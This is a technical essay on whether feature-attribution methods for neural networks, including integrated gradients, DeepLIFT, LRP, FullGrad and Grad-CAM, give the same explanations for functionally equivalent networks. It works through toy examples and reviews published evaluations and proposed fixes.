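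The practical benefit is that a map stays the same when engineers refactor a network, fold its layers or export it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, and they suggest that specialists could use such maps to decide borderline cases. If a supplier folded the network's normalisation layers, every grade would stay the same. A specialist would have no reason to read a borderline case differently, so a changed map would mislead her. With an invariant method, engineers could also store a few maps before rewriting a network and compare them afterwards, and any real difference would mean that the function had changed.

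The argument depends on which output counts as behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for outputs between 0 and 1, such as softmax probabilities, while many users explain the class score. Suppose someone alters a classifier to add the first pixel's brightness to every class score. Its probabilities stay the same for every image, but the derivative of every class score with respect to that pixel rises by 1. The alteration therefore changes a gradient map of a class score but not one of a probability. Someone who cares only about the probabilities should explain a probability or the difference between two class scores, since the alteration affects neither.

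### Why the input gradient qualifies

The derivative of the score with respect to pixel value $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{f(x + \varepsilon e_i) - f(x)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for that pixel value and 0 for all others. The right-hand side contains only values of $f$ at $x$ and close to it. If two networks have equal outputs for all inputs, the fraction is the same for every $\varepsilon$, and so is its limit. This proves that the input gradient is implementation invariant. The proof needs the networks to agree only in some small region around $x$.

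Software does not compute the gradient from this formula. It multiplies derivatives layer by layer, using the chain rule, and those derivatives do depend on the implementation. But the dependence cancels. Take the split $f = h \circ g$ from the previous section, with a reversible operation $T$ added at the end of $g$ and undone at the start of $h$. Writing $D$ for the matrix of derivatives of each part, the rewritten network gives

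$$Dh'\,Dg' = Dh\,(DT)^{-1}\,DT\,Dg = Dh\,Dg.$$

In the earlier example, squaring an activation of 4 lowers the derivative of the score from 1 to 0.125, but the derivative of the square is 8, and 8 × 0.125 = 1. The derivatives cancel in this way for any $T$ that is differentiable in both directions, including flipping the grid, which produced a mirror-image Grad-CAM map. They do not cancel in Grad-CAM because it multiplies averaged derivatives of $h$ by the activations, whereas the chain rule multiplies derivatives of $h$ by the derivatives of $g$.

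The proof concerns the true derivative, but software can return a different value at points where a ReLU switches on or off. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. If software sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0, a common choice, the chain rule gives 0 for this expression at $x = 0$, but 1 for a network that outputs $x$ directly. Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, claim invariance for their own gradient-based method provided that the networks are differentiable at the points where the method evaluates them. Strictly, the individual units must be differentiable there too, because the expression above is differentiable at zero and software can still get its derivative wrong.

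Rounding also limits the axiom's practical benefit. A folded or exported network usually differs from the original by tiny numerical errors, so the two are not exactly equivalent, and functions with nearly equal outputs can have very different gradients. For example, adding $10^{-6}\sin(10^6 x)$ to a function changes its value by at most a millionth but can change its derivative by 1. Folding should be much less harmful because it normally changes the computed derivatives only slightly, but this doesn't follow from the axiom.

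### Integrated gradients and completeness

The gradient satisfies the axiom, but it is often a poor measure of credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only input and the output would be 0 at $x = 0$.

The same thing happens in image classifiers. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues darkened thirty ImageNet photographs to various degrees and found that GoogLeNet's score for the top class levelled off in all of them as the brightness increased, usually at about a fifth of full brightness. In a photograph of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas slightly raised the score, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the large gradients did not mark the pixels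 that the prediction depended on.

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by collecting gradients on the way to the image. The user picks a baseline $x'$, often a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image $x$. The attribution of pixel value $i$ is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

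In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

This agreement is an instance of completeness, the property that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. To derive it, consider how fast the score changes as $\alpha$ increases. By the chain rule,

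$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. A ReLU network has no derivative at some points, but the argument still works if such points are isolated along the line.

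Invariance follows from the proof for the gradient, because the formula uses the image, the baseline and input gradients of $f$, all of which are the same for equivalent networks. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, which Sundararajan and colleagues found accurate to within 5%. The sum is also invariant, as long as the points are the same.

The derivation of completeness also works for curved paths, even those that depend on the model. In guided integrated gradients, the path depends on the size of the input gradients, so Sarpong and Commey list the method as only conditionally invariant. But equivalent networks have the same input gradients, so with the same settings they also get the same path.

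An exception arises when the function has no derivative anywhere on the line from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example $\max(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal at every point on the line, integrated gradients is undefined, but software will still return an answer. If a network computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and the software sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0, the attributions are 0 and 1. If the network computes it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$, they are 1 and 0. Both pairs correctly sum to 1, the change in the function's output, but the implementation alone determines which variable gets the credit. Max-pooling over an evenly coloured part of an image can create such ties, although they mostly shift credit between neighbouring pixels.

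### Methods that only query the model

Like occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP need no derivatives. RISE makes many copies of the image with random parts covered, and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which it stayed visible. LIME also masks the image at random, then fits a linear model that predicts the score based on which parts are visible, and uses the coefficients as attributions. SHAP is a family of methods based on the Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when a feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. KernelSHAP, its general-purpose version, estimates these values with a regression similar to LIME's.

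All four methods send a series of altered images to the model and compute the map from the scores it returns. Two equivalent networks receive the same first image, because the method has no scores yet. If the first $k$ scores agree, the method has the same information in both cases, so it sends the same next image, and the networks return the same score because they are equivalent. By induction, all the scores agree, and so do the maps.

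This argument assumes that the baseline, the masks and the random draws are the same in both runs. With fresh random masks, RISE can give two different maps for the same network. Yavari and colleagues therefore claim invariance for their method only when the random draws are the same.

DeepSHAP, a faster version of SHAP for neural networks, may depend on the implementation because it extends the rules of DeepLIFT, which do. Score-CAM uses only forward passes, but it builds its masks from hidden feature maps, so its masked images can differ between equivalent networks.

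### DeepLIFT and LRP on two equivalent networks

The two equivalent networks from the first section show how rule-based backpropagation departs from this pattern. They are

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At the input (3, 1) both give 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both give 0, so there is a change of 1 to share out.

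Integrated gradients uses the line from the baseline to the input, which consists of the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$. Both networks output 0 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and $2\alpha - 1$ after that. The gradient is (0, 0) on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second. The attributions are therefore 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for $x_1$ and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 for $x_2$ in both networks.

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline. Its Rescale rule replaces the derivative of a ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In $f$, the inner ReLUs pass on their changes of 3 and 1 in full. The input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, a change of 2, while its output changes by only 1. The ratio of 0.5 halves both contributions, to 1.5 and −0.5.

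In $g$, the subtraction happens earlier. The input to the first inner ReLU goes from −1 to 2, a change of 3, but its output changes by only 2, so the contribution of $x_1$ is multiplied by 2/3 and falls from 3 to 2. The input and output of the outer ReLU both go from 0 to 1, which leaves the contributions unchanged, and the attributions are 2 and −1.

In both networks, a ReLU removes part of the change. DeepLIFT splits this loss between the two inputs in $f$, where the ReLU comes after they are combined, but assigns all of it to $x_1$ in $g$, where the ReLU comes before they are combined.

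Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule, which does not hold in general for finite changes. Their formula does not show the problem, because it compares one ratio of changes with a product of two such ratios, in which the intermediate change cancels whenever it is not zero. The problem can arise only when a unit has at least two inputs, as the outer ReLU does here.

LRP starts from the score and shares out each unit's relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it. In the basic rule, as Sarpong and Commey state it, the shares are proportional to activation times weight:

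$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

In $f$, the outer unit receives 3 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. These add up to 2, so LRP splits the score of 1 into 3/2 and −1/2. In $g$, the outer unit receives 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so the split is 2 and −1. Each inner unit has one input and passes its relevance on unchanged. LRP therefore gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT for both networks, which agrees with what Sundararajan and colleagues report, that both methods treat the two networks differently.

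The rule above leaves the bias out of the denominator. If the bias takes a share like any other input, the denominator in $f$ becomes 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the attributions become 3 and −1. In $g$, $x_1$ receives 3/2 of the inner unit's relevance of 2, which is also 3, and $x_2$ receives −1, so the attributions for the two networks now match. They match because an active ReLU's activation equals the denominator when the bias is included. The activation and denominator therefore cancel at every layer, leaving the input multiplied by the ordinary gradient. But the attributions now add up to 2 instead of 1, because the biases receive the remaining −1.

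The table shows the results, along with two query-based methods for comparison. Occlusion here replaces one input at a time with 0, and the Shapley values also use 0 as the baseline.

| Method | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Shapley values | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Occlusion | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP, bias takes a share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
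| LRP, bias left out | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Sarpong and Commey nevertheless list DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and LRP with standard rules as invariant in one of their tables. Their main comparison, however, marks both as conditional. For LRP, the conditions are standard rules and no bias terms. The calculation supports this, at least for the basic rule, because both versions of LRP reduce to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. Since $f$ and $g$ each contain a bias of −1, the counterexample does not contradict the conditional claim.

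For DeepLIFT, the stated conditions are the Rescale rule and a suitable architecture. Sarpong and Commey cite a result that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients coincide for networks made of linear layers and functions like the ReLU. Both $f$ and $g$ are such networks, yet DeepLIFT gives them different attributions. The cited result holds only in the limit of small changes to the input, where no ReLU switches on or off between the baseline and the image. A black baseline usually differs from the image by far too much for the result to apply.

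Removing the biases is also not enough for DeepLIFT unless the baseline is zero. One can replace the constant 1 in the two networks with a third input:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

These networks are equivalent and have no biases. If $x_3$ is 1 in both the input and the baseline, DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same conflicting attributions as before, so the unconditional entries are wrong. Sarpong and Commey mention elsewhere that a method based on finite changes in a ReLU network can be complete without being invariant.

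### FullGrad's bias terms

FullGrad tries to keep the ordinary gradient and still account for the whole score, by adding the contributions of the biases. In a ReLU network,

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_b b\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial b},$$

where the second sum runs over all biases $b$. At (3, 1), gradient times input gives 3 and −1 in both example networks. The only bias is −1, and the derivative of the output with respect to it is 1, so it contributes −1. The total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, as it should be.

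The total bias term is implementation invariant, because it equals the score minus the sum of gradient times input, and the function determines both. The two implementations differ in which unit contains the bias. In $g$ it is in a unit that depends only on $x_1$, so one could reasonably assign it to $x_1$, which gives attributions of 2 and −1. In $f$ it is in the outer unit, which depends on both inputs, so there is no equally clear choice.

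A heat map requires such a choice, since every contribution must be assigned to some pixels or left out. Placing each bias term at the position of its unit would make the map depend on the implementation. Sharing the total equally among all inputs would avoid this and give 2.5 and −1.5 in both networks, but for an image it would only add the same amount to every pixel.

Sarpong and Commey list FullGrad as both invariant and complete, but the formula they print adds the full bias total to every input. In the example, this gives 2 and −2, which sum to 0 instead of 1. Read literally, the formula is invariant but not complete. Making it complete requires a rule for dividing the bias terms among the inputs, and whether the method stays invariant depends on that rule.

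### What the axiom leaves open

Invariance alone does not make an attribution informative. A map that is zero everywhere and the output of an edge detector are both invariant, because neither depends on the network. The invariant methods in the table above give three different pairs of attributions for the same function and input. The axiom is therefore at most a necessary condition, and any case for a particular method needs further axioms.

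Completeness rules out the zero map. Dividing $f(x) - f(x')$ equally among all pixels would satisfy completeness, but it violates the dummy axiom, which requires zero credit for any input the function does not depend on. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy these three axioms together with invariance. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry, meaning it gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have equal values in both the image and the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples to both claims.

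The first claim can fail for a product of two inputs. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Raising $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, or (0, 1), while the opposite order gives (1, 0). A method defined as twice the first attribution minus the second satisfies all four axioms, but here it gives (−1, 2), so $x_1$ gets negative credit although raising it never lowers the product.

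Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude such cases with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. For smooth functions, adding this axiom leaves exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose paths never turn back. These include both integrated gradients and Shapley values. The theorem does not list implementation invariance as an assumption, because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define an attribution method as taking a function as its input, which already guarantees it.

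Their paper gives four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients. Two of the sets include affine scale invariance, which means that attributions stay the same when one changes the units of an input, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and converts the baseline to match.

| Axioms | Methods compared |
|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | methods that use a single path that never turns back |
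| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | all methods with a baseline |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | all methods with a baseline |
| A fixed division of credit for products of powers, continuity | all methods with a baseline, for smooth functions only |

The first three results apply to ReLU networks wherever integrated gradients is defined, but for these networks the third requires either non-decreasing positivity or a derivative-free version of symmetric monotonicity.

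The argument relies heavily on the less familiar axioms, which are easier to dispute. Proportionality says that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's credit should be proportional to its value. This makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for machine learning. Symmetric monotonicity says that if the output is everywhere at least as sensitive to one input as to another, the first should receive at least as much credit per unit of change.

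The fourth set prescribes the answer for simple functions. For $x_1^{100} x_2$, with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 2, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, because $x_1$ occurs a hundred times in the product. The Shapley value gives each input half, because setting either one to zero makes the output zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the integrated gradients division more equitable. Sundararajan and colleagues are more hesitant about a similar case, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally, and they call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

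Even the dummy axiom has exceptions. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) deliberately give credit to inputs that the model ignores if they cause inputs that it uses. In their application to gene activity, a gene that regulates another can receive credit even if the model uses only the second gene. Their method needs a causal graph and an additional model of how the inputs depend on each other, and they claim implementation invariance only under conditions on both.

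Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, because no cost-sharing method can satisfy every desirable property. Their theorems support integrated gradients for users who accept one of the four sets of axioms. The case for implementation invariance requires none of these sets, but it does assume that an attribution is about a network's behaviour.

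## The case for reading a hidden layer

An engineer who has to repair or shrink a classifier needs to know how that particular network computes its scores. An implementation-invariant map leaves this out because it is the same for every network with the same outputs. A map that changes with the hidden layers may carry that information.

### Explaining one particular network

Suppose two networks both output $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. The first has a hidden unit that computes $x_1 + x_2$ and another that passes on $x_3$. The second has a hidden unit that computes $x_2 + x_3$ and another that passes on $x_1$. At the input (5, 1, 0), both output 6. Removing the unit that adds two inputs reduces the first network's output to 0 and the second's to 5. The networks are functionally equivalent, so no experiment on the inputs alone could distinguish them.

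Two of the three researchers who proposed implementation invariance turned to hidden units a year later. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) measured how much each hidden unit contributes to a prediction. They relied on "the network's own abstraction", meaning its filters, because a network may represent an image in ways that match no human concept. In a GoogLeNet classifier with 5,484 filters, they found that 5 to 10 filters accounted for the classification of a given image. Over a sample of 100 images, removing an average of 3.7 filters changed the predicted class. One influential filter responded to glare and another to red regions, across photographs with different labels.

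This work doesn't contradict the axiom, which restricts how a method divides credit among the inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues divide credit among hidden units, which can differ between equivalent networks. Grad-CAM shares features with both approaches, because it computes its values from hidden units but displays them over the image.

Rule-based backpropagation has a similar defence. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) describe LRP and related methods as explaining a prediction "from a message-passing point of view", which depends by design on the network's structure. They still consider invariance desirable from a functional perspective and propose a way to restore it.

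### Grad-CAM's design and original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues read a late layer because it combines class meaning with position and takes little computation to use. Their method needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass per image, which they say is typically an order of magnitude faster than covering patches and classifying each altered image. In a 200-layer network that answers questions about pictures, they also found that the maps changed little between most adjacent layers, with larger changes where the layers changed size.

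The Grad-CAM paper first tested its maps on object localization in ImageNet. It kept the parts of each map above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected part. On VGG-16, the error rate for the top predicted class was 56.51% with Grad-CAM, compared with 61.12% for boxes derived from the input gradient and 57.20% for CAM on a rebuilt network. When any of the top five predictions counted, CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM, with an error rate of 45.14% against 46.41%. These figures measure how well a map locates the object, not how well it shows how the network reached its score.

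To test faithfulness to the model, Selvaraju and colleagues compared each map with an occlusion map. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. All three correlations are low. Occlusion depends only on the function the network computes, so the original evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful rests on its agreement with an implementation-invariant method.

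The two human studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. In the first, 43 online workers saw maps made from photographs that contained two kinds of object and said which kind each map showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 for images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. So the maps carried some information about the networks beyond their predictions. But AlexNet and VGG-16 are not functionally equivalent, and an input-based map could in principle reveal the same difference.

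Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to make the kind of repair the engineer has in mind. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on image-search pictures, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%. A Grad-CAM map can therefore lead to a useful correction, although the researchers did not check whether an input-based map would have led to it too.

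Another demonstration by Selvaraju and colleagues can support either side. They made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat, and VGG-16 then assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still marked the right animals, although the network now gave both classes probabilities close to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness. On the mechanistic view, the late layer may still hold evidence about the animals that the final probabilities do not show. Someone who wants an explanation of the network's behaviour could object that the maps barely changed when its answer changed completely.

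### What the randomisation checks show

Sensitivity to a network's internals is useful only if it reflects something the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its saliency maps changed. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until every layer was random. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. They also tried randomising one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in the others. In a separate test, they trained small networks on images with shuffled labels, to more than 95% accuracy on the training set, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

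The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed these checks. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers had random weights. Integrated gradients gave mixed results, as the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed.

Guided Grad-CAM's maps barely respond to the network's weights, which weakens the human studies. When the workers rated VGG-16 as more reliable, they may have been reacting to the difference in architecture between the two networks rather than to what each had learned.

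Grad-CAM passed, but on one of Adebayo and colleagues' measures, the structural similarity index, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods. The index compares local patterns of brightness, and a Grad-CAM map is a small grid enlarged into smooth blobs, so two such maps may score as similar even when they highlight different places.

Passing the checks does not show that a map describes the mechanism. Random weights change the network's function as well as its hidden layers, so a method that uses only the function can pass, as the input gradient does. Passing also does not show that a map is correct. A random pattern generated from a checksum of the weights would change at every stage but explain nothing. Adebayo and colleagues present the checks as a way to reject methods, because a map that does not respond to something a task depends on is unsuitable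 for that task.

Later work questions even the rejections. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the checks' results depend on the distribution of the images. It compares trained models with a random one on purpose-built tasks, such as images with several objects of which only one determines the label. Both the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation pass this version, so the checks give no reason to prefer either. Pahde and colleagues advise caution about a related check, which gives a method a higher score when its maps differ between classes. A method that concentrates on the main object will produce similar maps for every class, so it will score worse even if its localization has improved.

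### Separating bookkeeping from mechanism

The main objection to the argument from mechanism is that a Grad-CAM map can also change when the mechanism does not. In the toy network of the earlier sections, adding 2 to every activation in a channel and subtracting the effect later lit up two corners of the map that had been dark. The rewritten network still detects the same patterns and combines them in the same way.

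Two papers from 2026 study the same problem in other measurements of hidden layers. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, proposes that a measurement can be interpreted as a property of a model's function only if it stays the same under every change of hidden coordinates that the architecture allows and that preserves the function. The changes in this study are rotations and reflections, which replace each hidden activation with a mixture of all of them while preserving distances.

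Karasan applied rotations to the hidden activations of five language models, in a procedure that uses those activations to judge whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The procedure first compares the activations with copies in which each coordinate is shuffled separately, to count how many directions of variation stand out. A rotation leaves the variation in the activations unchanged, but it changes the shuffled copies. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of the texts and the final judgement for 26%. Repeating the procedure with new random shuffles and no rotation changed none of 1,200 judgements. Scores built from inner products between activations, which rotations preserve, stayed the same up to rounding error. They separated texts with the evidence from texts without it about equally well, so the dependence on coordinates did not improve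 accuracy in this case.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examines the use of gradients to decide which parts of a transformer to remove. A transformer's attention heads compare pieces of the input through the product of two weight matrices, so doubling the first matrix and halving the second changes the gradients with respect to each matrix but leaves every output the same. Across 66 tests, a median of one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three after such rescaling. In the most extreme case, Kim removed 22 heads from each of two networks that had made identical predictions. The rankings differed on four of the heads, and the pruned networks had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%.

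Removing a head and measuring the change in output gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests. Which head matters most is a fact about the network's internals, so a measurement can describe the mechanism without depending on the units in which the network stores its numbers. Kim also notes that products of activations and gradients, such as those in Grad-CAM, cancel this kind of rescaling. Neither paper tests Grad-CAM or the addition of constants, so their results apply to Grad-CAM only by analogy.

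Some differences between networks that compute the same function have practical consequences. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then rewrote them without changing their function, for example by rescaling units or adding ones that the output ignores. When they added random noise to the weights, most of the rewritten networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, which would matter to someone who intends to round the weights. They also proved that, for networks with two linear layers, the solutions most robust to such noise all have the same pairwise similarities between the hidden activations for different inputs, although the activations can still differ by a rotation.

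By this standard a constant shift can be harmful, because an error in the next layer's weight does more damage when it multiplies a larger activation. But a Grad-CAM map does not measure robustness to noise, and no one would learn of the risk from an extra bright corner.

Intervening on the hidden layer is a more direct way to separate how a network encodes its computation from what it computes. The engineer can replace a channel's activations with those it has for a reference image. For channel 1 of the toy network, the reference activations are 0 before the shift and 2 after it, and the replacement lowers the score by 2 in both versions. The two versions also agree under any other reversible change to a single channel, because the change affects the real and reference activations alike. Setting channel 1 to zero instead lowers the score by 2 in the original version but by 6 after the shift,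 because the shift changes which original activation zero corresponds to.

This test still gives different results for the two networks that add three numbers. With a reference input of zeros, replacing the adding unit's activation lowers the output by 6 in one network and by 1 in the other. The difference reflects which inputs each network combines first, which is part of how it computes its answer.

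### Canonisation

One response is canonisation, which keeps the attribution method but standardises the networks before explaining them. Pahde and colleagues focus on removing batch normalisation. In VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, the normalisation follows a convolution, so folding it into that convolution is enough.

DenseNet is harder because it applies a ReLU between the normalisation and the convolution, which prevents the two from merging. Pahde and colleagues therefore move the ReLU before the normalisation and change its cut-off from zero to the value that the normalisation would have turned into zero. The normalisation can then merge with the convolution. Another difficulty arises if the convolution pads the edges of its input with zeros. The normalisation never shifted those zeros, so the merged bias would have to vary with position, which a standard convolution does not allow.

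They measured the effect on Excitation Backprop and two versions of LRP, using images from 50 ImageNet classes. They did not test Grad-CAM. To score faithfulness, they blurred regions in order of relevance and recorded how far the class score fell, so that higher scores are better. The results varied considerably between networks:

| Network and method | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
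|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, Excitation Backprop | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| DenseNet-121, LRP (ε+ rules) | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| VGG-16, LRP (ε+ rules) | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, LRP (ε+ rules) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0, LRP (α2β1 rules) | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Most localization scores also improved, again with exceptions for EfficientNet. Making the networks uniform through canonisation therefore often improved these methods' explanations, but not always.

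In the folding example, canonisation would make Grad-CAM give 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0 at the convolution's output for both versions of the network, but this map depends on the convention chosen. The opposite convention, which moves every bias out of the convolution into a separate step, would make both versions give 1, 0.33, 0, 0, provided the original convolution had no bias of its own. Agreement between the two versions does not show which map is the better explanation.

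Removing normalisation layers also leaves many other differences in place. The two-input networks $f$ and $g$ of Sundararajan and colleagues contain no such layers, so this form of canonisation doesn't change them, and their hidden activations remain 3 and 2. Nor does it undo a flipped grid. A procedure that gave all equivalent networks a single form could also be used to test whether any two networks are equivalent, which is a much harder task than folding.

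Kim's more recent remedy instead rescales the matrices in each pair to the same overall size before computing the gradients. With this balancing, differently scaled versions of a network led to the same choice of heads in every test, but Kim warns that removing the chosen heads can still reduce accuracy. A similar balancing of channels might help Score-CAM and the original Ablation-CAM, which, unlike Grad-CAM, are affected by the scale of a channel.

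### Subtracting the activations at a reference image

Another remedy changes Grad-CAM's formula. Run a reference image $x'$ through the network, for example a black one, and subtract its activations $A_k^{\mathrm{ref}}$ before weighting:

$$L_{\mathrm{ref}}(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k \big(A_k(i,j) - A_k^{\mathrm{ref}}(i,j)\big)\Big).$$

A constant added to a channel raises both activations by the same amount, so it drops out of the difference. In the folding example, suppose the convolution's output for the reference image is 0 at every position before folding and therefore 2 after it. The differences are then

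$$(3, 1, -1, -3) - 0 = (5, 3, 1, -1) - 2 = (3, 1, -1, -3).$$

The channel weight is 0.1875 in both networks, so both maps are 1, 0.33, 0, 0 after rescaling. In this example, it no longer matters whether the software reads the raw layer or the output of the ReLU, because both give the same map. The ReLU's activations are 5, 3, 1 and 0, its reference activations are all 2, and the differences are 3, 1, −1 and −2.

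The cancellation also holds when channels are mixed. If the new activations are $A'(i,j) = M A(i,j) + b(i,j)$, where the offset $b$ can vary with position, the differences are the old ones multiplied by $M$, and Grad-CAM's weights compensate for $M$ as before.

But subtraction changes what the map means. The third position of the folding example has a rectified activation of 1 and contributes to the score, but it is dark in the new map because a black image would have produced a 2 there. The map now explains the difference between the image's score and the reference image's score, and a different reference can give a different map.

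Several kinds of change remain uncorrected. The hidden unit that receives $x_1$ has an activation of 0 at the baseline (0, 0) in both $f$ and $g$, because the ReLU in $g$ turns −1 into 0. Subtracting 0 leaves the activations at 3 and 2. In the earlier example, squaring a channel and later taking the square root still changes the map when the reference activations are zero. Flipping the grid still gives a mirror-image map, because it flips the reference activations too.

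### Integrated Grad-CAM and conductance

*Integrated Grad-CAM*, by Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, combines the subtraction with the idea behind integrated gradients, following a straight line from a baseline image to the real one. At each of 20 points on the line, the method adds up the derivatives for each channel, multiplies the total by the change in that channel's activations from the baseline, sums over the channels and applies a ReLU. The map is the average of the 20 results.

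Sattarzadeh and colleagues wanted to correct for flat regions of the function, as integrated gradients does. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, their method scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on measures of localization and faithfulness but required more computation. They did not test whether equivalent networks receive the same map. According to their formula, constant shifts and mixtures of channels cancel at every point on the line, and therefore in the average.

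The formula still fails on $f$ and $g$. Along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 1), the derivative with respect to the hidden unit that receives $x_1$ is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. In the second half, the unit's activation is $3\alpha$ in $f$ and $3\alpha - 1$ in $g$. Averaging the product of activation and derivative over the whole line gives 1.125 in $f$ and 0.625 in $g$.

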